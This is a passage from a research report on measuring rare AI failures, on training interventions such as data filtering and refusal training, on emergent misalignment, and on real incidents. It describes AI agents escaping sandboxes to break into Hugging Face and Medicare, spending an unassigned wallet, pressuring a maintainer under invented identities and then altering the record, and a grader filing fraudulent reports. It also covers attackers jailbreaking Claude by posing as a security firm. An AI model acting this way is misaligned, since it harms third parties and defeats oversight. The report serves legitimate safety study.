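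The results do not mean that an attacker could easily get these answers from a commercial service. A company that monitors accounts could easily spot someone who sent the same harmful request thousands of times. But if thousands of people each asked once, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be the same, and no account would stand out. Commercial services may also have filters outside the model. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 requests and a filter independently misses one in 100 of those answers, a harmful answer reaches the user once in a million requests. The rate is higher if the harmful answers the model gives tend to be ones that the filter has trouble detecting.

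### Getting an estimate from fewer samples

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. In this statistical method, researchers draw from a second source in which the rare event is common, then correct for the difference. Here the second source is a version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. Let p(x) be the probability that the model under test gives answer x, and q(x) the probability that the second model gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. With k answers from the second model, the estimated elicitation probability is

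(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Suppose there is one possible harmful answer, which the tested model gives one time in 10,000 and the second model gives half the time. Of 1,000 answers from the second model, about 500 will be harmful. Each is weighted by 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 500 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the tested model's true rate. If the researchers had sampled the tested model 1,000 times instead, they would have had a 90% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

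Real models can give many different harmful answers, and the method becomes unreliable if the second model rarely gives the ones the tested model is most likely to give. Angell and colleagues chose their second model to limit this problem, and matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and invented facts, in tests with 20 harmless but leading questions for each. It can therefore measure a model's own unwanted behaviour as well as its response to misuse, if researchers know what to look for.

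Importance sampling of this kind requires access to the model's weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that needs only the model's answers, so it can test closed models. The method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If a tenth of prompts produce a long answer, a tenth of those produce a much longer one and a tenth of those produce an extreme one, the chance of an extreme answer is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. At each stage, the method searches for prompts similar to those that have produced the longest answers so far. Eshra and colleagues used it to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write excessively long answers. They generated the prompts artificially and caution that the results are not rates for real use. The method also depends on behaviour that varies by degree,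 as length does, so it would be harder to apply to a model that either refuses completely or helps completely.

### How much depends on the wording

Rare failures are often concentrated in a few inputs. When Kim and colleagues tested small models on variations of school mathematics problems, 82% of one model's failures on one problem occurred when the fraction 2/7 appeared in it. They needed up to 156 times fewer runs when they focused on the inputs most likely to cause failures.

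Refusals can be just as uneven. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the refusals. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million in the original wording and 28% in the worst rewording. The lower figure is too small to check with 10,000 direct samples, but the higher one is easy to check, and direct sampling of the worst rewordings did produce harmful answers much sooner. In a case like this, someone seeking a harmful answer would gain far more by rephrasing the request than by repeating it.

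An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to a model's safety in general use. A developer also needs to know how elicitation probabilities vary across requests, especially how high the highest ones are.

### Predicting the most dangerous request

Jones and colleagues call the highest elicitation probability in a set of requests the "worst-query risk". They predict it for a large set from a small one, using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually high or low values. Their method has four steps:

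1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test requests, and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A higher probability gives a higher score. One in a million becomes about −2.6, and 50% becomes about 0.4.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate what share S of all requests would score at least as high as each one. For the highest score in a test of 1,000 requests, S is about 1/1,000.
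3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to these ten points. The slope a is negative because fewer requests reach higher scores.
4. Extend the line to the size of the larger set.

For a set of n requests, the useful score is the one that only one request in n reaches. Call it ψₙ. Its share is S = 1/n, and ln(1/n) = −ln n, so

−ln n = aψₙ + b

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues print the second formula with a minus sign in front of b, but that does not follow from the first. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give it with the plus sign. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that corresponds to ψₙ, undoing the conversion in the first step gives

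−ln Q(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

Since a is negative, the right-hand side shrinks by a fixed proportion each time n grows tenfold. If we write Q(n) as a power of ten, such as 10⁻⁶, the size of the exponent shrinks by that proportion too.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 requests and finds that the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% reach 10⁻⁴·⁵. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 6 to 4.5, so the developer would forecast that it will shrink by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests.

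| Number of requests | Exponent | Forecast for the worst request | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 1 in 340 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9 | 1 in 79 | Forecast |

The worst request in the test would almost never draw a harmful answer, but the worst of 100,000 would draw one about once in 340 tries, which is within reach of a patient attacker. The line has a slope of about −8.0 and a constant, b, of about −25.6. With the sign of b as printed in the formula, the estimate for the worst of 100,000 requests would be 99% instead of 0.3%.

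Even if no single request is very dangerous, small probabilities can add up. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when people send each of n requests once, which is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If 100,000 different requests each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, this chance is again about 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast the worst-query risk from small samples of these requests, then compared the forecasts with the actual maximum in much larger samples. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each (the model before post-training).

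Of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. For worst-query risk, 72% of forecasts across all the test sizes tried were that close. The average error in these forecasts was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were so small that even these errors averaged less than two percentage points. The method is more useful for showing whether a risk is negligible or substantial than for giving an exact rate.

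Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because a developer may release a model that is less safe than it seems. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. According to Schwarzer and Niekum, the method tends to overestimate risk because it treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as roughly a one-in-1,000 event. On a logarithmic scale, the highest score is on average rarer than that, so the fitted line is too steep.

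Most of these tests used a stand-in for harm. Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that a model would write one particular sentence, or a key word in it, because this takes much less computation than sampling answers, although a model could convey the same information in many other ways. In a smaller, more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 answers per request and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5 or less. When the highest elicitation probability was below 50% in the small sample but above 50% in the large one, the method predicted the change 75% of the time.

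The method also worked for behaviour that no user had asked for. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by five percentage points on average. A model's answers to such questions may differ from what it would do as an agent. The same mathematics applies, however, whether the rare answer helps a criminal or reveals a bad tendency in the model.

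### Requests that the test leaves out

The forecasts depend on the test containing the same kinds of request as real use. Suppose one harmful request in 5,000 uses an unusual trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 harmful requests has about an 82% chance of missing the trick, while 100,000 in real use would include about 20 examples. In that case, the developer's line would describe only the ordinary requests, and might predict a worst case of 0.3% when the true figure was 50%.

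Schwarzer and Niekum found errors in this direction with real prompts. They used messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 open-weight models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. An offensive first word is a much milder failure than help with a weapon, and none of the models was a frontier model. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the accuracy figures from Jones and colleagues, because their requests on each subject all came from one model following similar instructions, and real users are more varied.

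Angell and colleagues successfully used one part of their collection of reworded requests to predict the worst cases in another part. But if they divided the rewordings at random, as their description suggests, nearly every original request would have had versions in both parts. Predicting the worst cases would then be easier than predicting the response to a new kind of request.

Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers would not study a model's refusals and adjust each attempt to get past them. Their forecasts are therefore a better guide to the risk from many people asking independently than to the risk from one determined expert. Both groups also tested models well behind today's best, and neither shows how often a current frontier model's refusals fail.

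### Forecasts from real conversations

OpenAI has tested forecasts against actual use of more recent models. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including prohibited content and deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers used the share of replies with a given problem as their forecast of how common it would be after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

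The simulation's forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates OpenAI later measured. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no better on average than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But they were more accurate than that assumption for eight of the 11 problems whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers may be able to fix, rather than to changes in what users asked.

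This approach uses real requests, but it is likely to miss very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations likely to produce failures and correcting for this afterwards, which is the idea behind importance sampling.

All these methods count behaviour that someone has already defined, so Williams and colleagues also had an automated system search the simulated replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. The search found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared, so it could have alerted OpenAI to the problem before release. But this is only one case of a fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence about whether such a search would catch an unforeseen behaviour that occurs once in a million replies.

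## Training experiments that change one property and watch the other

Researchers can test whether developers can change misuse potential and unpredictability separately by training two copies of a model that differ in one respect and comparing them. If the properties are separable, removing a dangerous capability should not affect the model's conduct, nor should changing its conduct affect its capabilities. Such experiments provide stronger evidence than comparisons between different companies' models, which differ in many ways. But they can miss side effects that nobody tests for, and training from scratch is so expensive that researchers usually do it with models far smaller than today's best.

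GovAI's 2026 review *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists two kinds of protection that developers build into the model itself: filtering the pre-training data and post-training techniques, of which refusal training is the most familiar.

### Filtering out hazardous knowledge

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on the same text without documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, or 8% to 9% of the total. They repeated some of the remaining text so that all the models trained on the same amount.

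The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with a multiple-choice test on subjects, such as virology, that stand in for weapons knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so they made harder versions. The filtered models did no better than chance on one version, in which they had to judge each answer without seeing the others. They showed no noticeable loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

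The effect may be larger in bigger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and hid individual medical tokens instead of dropping whole documents. The largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents dropped, the fraction was about 1/30. The model became slightly worse at biology, the most closely related subject, but not at other subjects.

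*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern when viral proteins are removed from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Increasing model size from 8 million to 3 billion parameters improved predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins, but the filtered model improved only about 36% as much as the unfiltered one. For other proteins, the two improved by nearly identical amounts.

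### How long filtering lasts

Anyone with an open-weight model can fine-tune it (train it further on examples they choose). O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of threat-related biology text, and the models substantially resisted the training throughout. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Some of them failed even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless encyclopedia articles, but the filtered models still lacked the threat-related knowledge after such training.

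Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an attacker could undo the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100 in computing costs, and they restored capabilities in their own largest protein model for about $80. Both figures assume that the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues think getting that data may be harder, since the dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

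Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made retraining harder by doing more than filtering medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the filtered documents. A model with about a billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is twenty times as much text, but still only about 0.01% of the amount used in the model's original training.

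Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that the user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their models a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one. Filtering therefore lowers misuse potential most for people who would not know what to look up.

### What filtering does to conduct

These experiments show that developers can remove one capability and keep others, but not that they can remove a capability without affecting conduct. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may affect behaviour in ways that standard benchmarks miss.

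Rathi and Radford tested one such effect by training their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones, then asking them new questions of both kinds. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Both filters targeted the same knowledge, but they had opposite effects on how well the model learned when to refuse.

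Before refusal training, the filtered models often answered medical questions with repetitive nonsense or fluent falsehoods. This makes them less useful to someone seeking medical knowledge, but also less reliable for an innocent user who does not realise that the models lack it.

Filtering seems to work less well against bad tendencies than against knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data without toxic text were not consistently more resistant to later retraining than unfiltered models. They suggest that precise facts come from a small share of documents, while a model can be rude or compliant without any specific knowledge. If so, filtering can reduce misuse that depends on specialised knowledge, but developers need other methods for most unwanted behaviour.

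### Refusal training

Refusal training mostly suppresses a capability, so users can recover it with a jailbreak or by fine-tuning the model, as Rathi and Radford describe in their review of earlier work. A jailbreak adds no knowledge to the model, so a model that responds to one with a competent answer must already have had the knowledge. Refusal training therefore lowers misuse potential mainly for people who can use a model only through a company's service, though even they can bring out rare failures by repeating requests.

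Training a model not to refuse can have unintended effects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request, for use in internal tests. They found that it sometimes recommended suicide to vulnerable users who had not asked about it. The researchers think that training the model to be helpful at all costs probably caused this. When a developer removes refusals to measure a model's full capability, the training may therefore change the model's behavior in other ways too.

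### Training on insecure code

In an experiment first released in 2025 and later published in a journal, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Some expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this spread of bad conduct beyond the trained task emergent misalignment.

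*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked after seeing interesting results, but 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. The 6% figure is the fairer estimate because those questions weren't selected for their results.

Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes another control condition, in which the same flawed code was presented as material for a security course and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. Both groups of models had practised writing vulnerable code, but only the group that gave it to unsuspecting users became broadly malicious. The experiment is strong evidence that one kind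 of bad conduct can lead to others, but much weaker evidence that a dangerous skill leads to bad conduct.

Wang and colleagues produced the same effect by training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Training on good advice about the same subjects had no such effect. Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health examples were wrong, while with code it took three quarters.

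### Which models are affected

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open-weight models. They fine-tuned one version of each model on secure code and another on insecure code, then had a separate model rate each version's completions of 240 unfinished sentences on a ten-point scale. They ran the whole procedure twice with different random settings. The table shows how many points lower the version trained on insecure code scored. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

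| Model | Parameters (billions) | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.1* | 4.4* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.0* | 1.2* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 1.0 | 2.1* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.3 | 2.3* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.3 | 1.0* |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 | No effect | No effect |

Only two of the 12 models were affected both times, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. But other training data can affect smaller models too. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The studies used different questions and graders, so their rates are not directly comparable.

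Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model during training. On average, the models had learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code before their conduct measurably worsened. In five of the seven runs in which conduct worsened, stopping early would have kept at least 90% of the skill and avoided a significant change in conduct. This is further evidence that the skill and the broader misconduct can be separated. However, an early copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one when given prompts designed to provoke misconduct, so the tendency may have been present before the ordinary test could detect it.

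### Why a narrow change spreads

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the harmful training, using a tool that breaks the activity into features, patterns that often correspond to recognisable ideas. One feature that became more active normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature in the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned versions reduced misalignment.

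Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pre-training. Bad advice is more typical of some characters than of others, so training on it strengthens those characters, along with everything else they tend to say. A simplified example shows how a weak hint could have a large effect, although fine-tuning does not literally work this way. Suppose the odds that a model will write as a malicious character instead of a helpful one start at one to a million, and that each training answer is 0.3% more likely to come from the malicious character. After 6,000 answers, the odds are

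(1/1,000,000) × 1.003⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 64

or 64 to 1 in favour of the malicious character. In the security course, a helpful teacher is just as likely to write the flawed code, so the multiplier is 1 and the odds never change.

Later experiments support this explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of internal directions that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct already had before fine-tuning. Blocking them throughout the harmful training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, and adding them to the original model produced rates of up to 45.4%. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced such features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on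 them did. A model may therefore learn a villainous character from stories without adopting it.

### How far the change can be reversed

After training on insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Fine-tuning it instead on good health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours did not fully return to their original levels.

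Adjusting a model's internal activity after training was less effective in the experiment with risky financial advice. Steering Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 21% and 24%, depending on the method.

Attempts to prevent misalignment through pre-training have been disappointing so far. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the discussion of AI in four models' pre-training data. This changed how the models behaved at first, but all four became misaligned after each of three kinds of harmful fine-tuning. In Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, GPT-4o became about as misaligned with refusal training as without it. When they instead used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers from o3-mini, the version with safety training became less misaligned than the version without it.

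### Predicting misalignment before training

Emergent misalignment surprised people because the training data contained none of the conduct that followed. A developer who read the 6,000 examples would have expected the model to write insecure code, and a coding test would have confirmed this. Even a test for misalignment can miss the problem. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on programming tasks, it scored 0% on their main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

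Researchers can now predict some of these effects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before harmful fine-tuning could help predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature strengthened when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though their test still found no misaligned answers. This gives an early warning, but only after some training.

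In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict misconduct from the training data alone. They used 5,000 questions about whether training a certain model on a certain dataset would noticeably increase one of 16 kinds of misconduct, such as flattery or deception. They scored each forecaster by how often it gave a higher probability to a case where the misconduct increased than to one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked for a forecast.

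Chen and colleagues did better by having a model inspect the dataset and rate how strongly and how broadly it encouraged misconduct. A formula then combined these ratings with how often the problem had appeared in earlier experiments and how often the model misbehaved before training. This method scored 0.80, even on new datasets and on stronger models than those used to fit the formula. Its Brier score was 0.134. The problems appeared in about 22% of cases, so a forecaster who always answered 22% would have scored about 0.17.

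The method is useful but far from dependable. It classified about 70% of outcomes correctly when good and bad ones were equally common. It covers only misconduct that somebody has already named, and that misconduct was measured with multiple-choice questions after training on 1,000 examples. The forecasts helped the researchers find harmful examples that OpenAI's data filter had let through, but removing them had no clear benefit in longer conversations. Other studies, from October and November 2026, found that screening training data does not reliably prevent such effects.

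### Safety and capability scores across models

Comparisons between existing models show which properties have tended to change together, but not why. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks into a single measure of capability, then calculated its correlation with scores on safety benchmarks, counting a higher score as safer.

| What a high safety score means | Correlation with capability |
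|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 0.62 to 0.79 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Breaking few ethical rules in text-based games | −0.53 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to weapons and cyberattacks | −0.88 to −0.81 |

About half of the benchmarks mostly tracked capability. Ren and colleagues warned that a company could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which they called "safetywashing". On the benchmarks most relevant to misuse potential, more capable models knew much more that an attacker could use, but their resistance to jailbreaks was only weakly related to capability. That correlation was −0.31 across 26 models, which could easily be due to chance.

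More capable models also flattered users more, so hazardous knowledge and one kind of bad conduct both increased with capability. Developers need not accept such patterns, since *Deep Ignorance* showed that a model can lose hazardous knowledge and keep its general ability. The figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama-3. A later comparison in *PropensityBench* used different measures and found almost no relationship between general ability and safe conduct.

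### Effects of each intervention

The training experiments support different conclusions for different interventions, and they tested some effects much more thoroughly than others.

| Intervention | Effect on misuse potential | Effect on unforeseen behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering hazardous text from pre-training data | Lowers it, but fine-tuning can restore the knowledge and users can supply it themselves | Little tested; hiding tokens made appropriate refusal easier to teach, while dropping documents made it harder |
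| Suppressing a subject during pre-training as well | Probably lowers it further; relearning the subject took 20 times as much text | Unknown |
| Refusal training | Lowers it while the safeguard holds, but leaves the capability in place | No protection against emergent misalignment from fine-tuning; some protection in reinforcement learning |
| Fine-tuning on insecure code given to unsuspecting users | The model becomes more willing to write flawed code | Broad misalignment in some models, which about 120 good examples mostly reversed in GPT-4o |
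| Fine-tuning on the same code as course material | The model still practises writing flawed code | Little broad misalignment |
| Stopping the insecure-code training early | Keeps 93% of the skill on average | No significant change on the ordinary test, though a hidden tendency may remain |

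## Incidents of misuse and of unforeseen behaviour

Real incidents are the most direct evidence of what people have done with frontier models and of what models have done unasked. Unlike controlled training experiments, however, they usually have several causes, and the public hears about them only if somebody notices and reports them. It helps to sort incidents by whether a person intended harm, whether the developer already knew that the model had the abilities it used, and whether anyone foresaw that the model would act as it did.

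### Spying with Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation that the company's investigators found and stopped. In September 2025, attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that some of the attempts succeeded and that Anthropic banned the attackers' accounts.

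Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The law firm Paul, Weiss says the group got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a cybersecurity firm testing defences. Claude then did 80% to 90% of the work on its own.

This could have happened without Claude behaving erratically. Claude did work that a real security firm might have asked for, and the work was harmful because of who asked for it, which is the problem of context that Narayanan and Kapoor described. The 80% to 90% figure is a share of the work, not a measure of uplift, since a state-backed group could probably have done much of it by hand, though more slowly.

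By 2026, every kind of attacker that Anthropic investigated was working this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In the most serious spying case, a group that Anthropic links to the Russian state targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

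The group used AI at every stage. Agents compiled lists of targets, ran the phishing campaigns, carried out parts of the break-ins and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security software began to detect the group's malware, agents reworked it until it escaped detection. People chose the targets, reviewed what the agents had stolen and adjusted the agents' instructions. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team identified the operation, and Microsoft had separately reported on one of the group's methods in July 2026.

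Criminals worked in a similar way. In one case, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. In another, attackers stole a company's key to an AI service and used it to attack other organisations for roughly three weeks. Checking the identity of account holders gives little protection against attackers who use someone else's account.

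Anthropic judges uplift in these cases by the speed, scale and depth of the attacks. Those are reasonable measures, but a spying campaign has no control group, so nobody knows what the same people would have achieved without Claude.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and intended the agents to work alone and without internet access.

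The agents bypassed both restrictions. They turned a server that supplied software packages into a message board, and used weaknesses in the same server to reach the internet, where they looked for answers to their tasks. They used previously unknown flaws and login credentials exposed online to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and download four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. In its written reasoning, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to finding a solution.

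Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They carried on because they had read that the test would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

Some people at OpenAI had seen earlier signs of this behaviour. On May 8, an agent given a spreadsheet task that was accidentally impossible tried to break through to the internet and failed. By May 26 other agents had succeeded, and around that time an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet use. A security tool raised an alarm on June 27. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. After an outage and some repairs, OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI did not detect the activity that led it to discover the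 break-in until July 19, three days after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The people who could have prevented the break-in therefore did not foresee it, although colleagues had already seen much of the behaviour behind it. The failure was in passing on those observations, which better tests of the model would not have fixed.

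### Cases that OpenAI found later

OpenAI then searched its records of past training and testing. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that one review covered "billions" of runs and found a break-in at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The article is based on emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a website for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government that it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information.

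OpenAI had documented the case internally by August 12 but did not tell the Australian government until September 10, 83 days after the break-in. It emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found the message the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the prime minister criticised OpenAI's response.

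*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by October 16. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI often discovered or disclosed them months later. In one case, an agent got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Another agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and spent money from it to finish a task. It questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

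In the most recent case, on October 6, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models' work tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. Unforeseen behaviour can therefore occur in the AI graders that a company relies on to catch misconduct, as well as in the models they check.

### Real people as targets during a test

AISI, the British government's testing body, was similarly surprised in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models worked on simulated networks. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents internet access to download tools. In ten runs, agents also acted against real people and organisations, in 19 separate ways.

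In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

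The behaviour began on July 25. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from, and AISI stopped every run within an hour. Nobody had been watching the agents as they worked. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as warning that detecting such incidents afterwards will not be enough.

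AISI's figures are unusual because they include the runs in which nothing went wrong.

| Model | Runs | Runs with actions against real targets | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

A developer could not use these shares to calculate how often the behaviour would occur in new runs, because the runs affected one another. One agent left messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity. The shares also describe models that the public could not have used, with open internet access and without their normal filters.

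### A gap in OpenAI's controls

On September 20, OpenAI was training an agent to search a stored copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the network's filtering and reached a public chatbot service on the live internet. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the agent ran for another two and a half hours.

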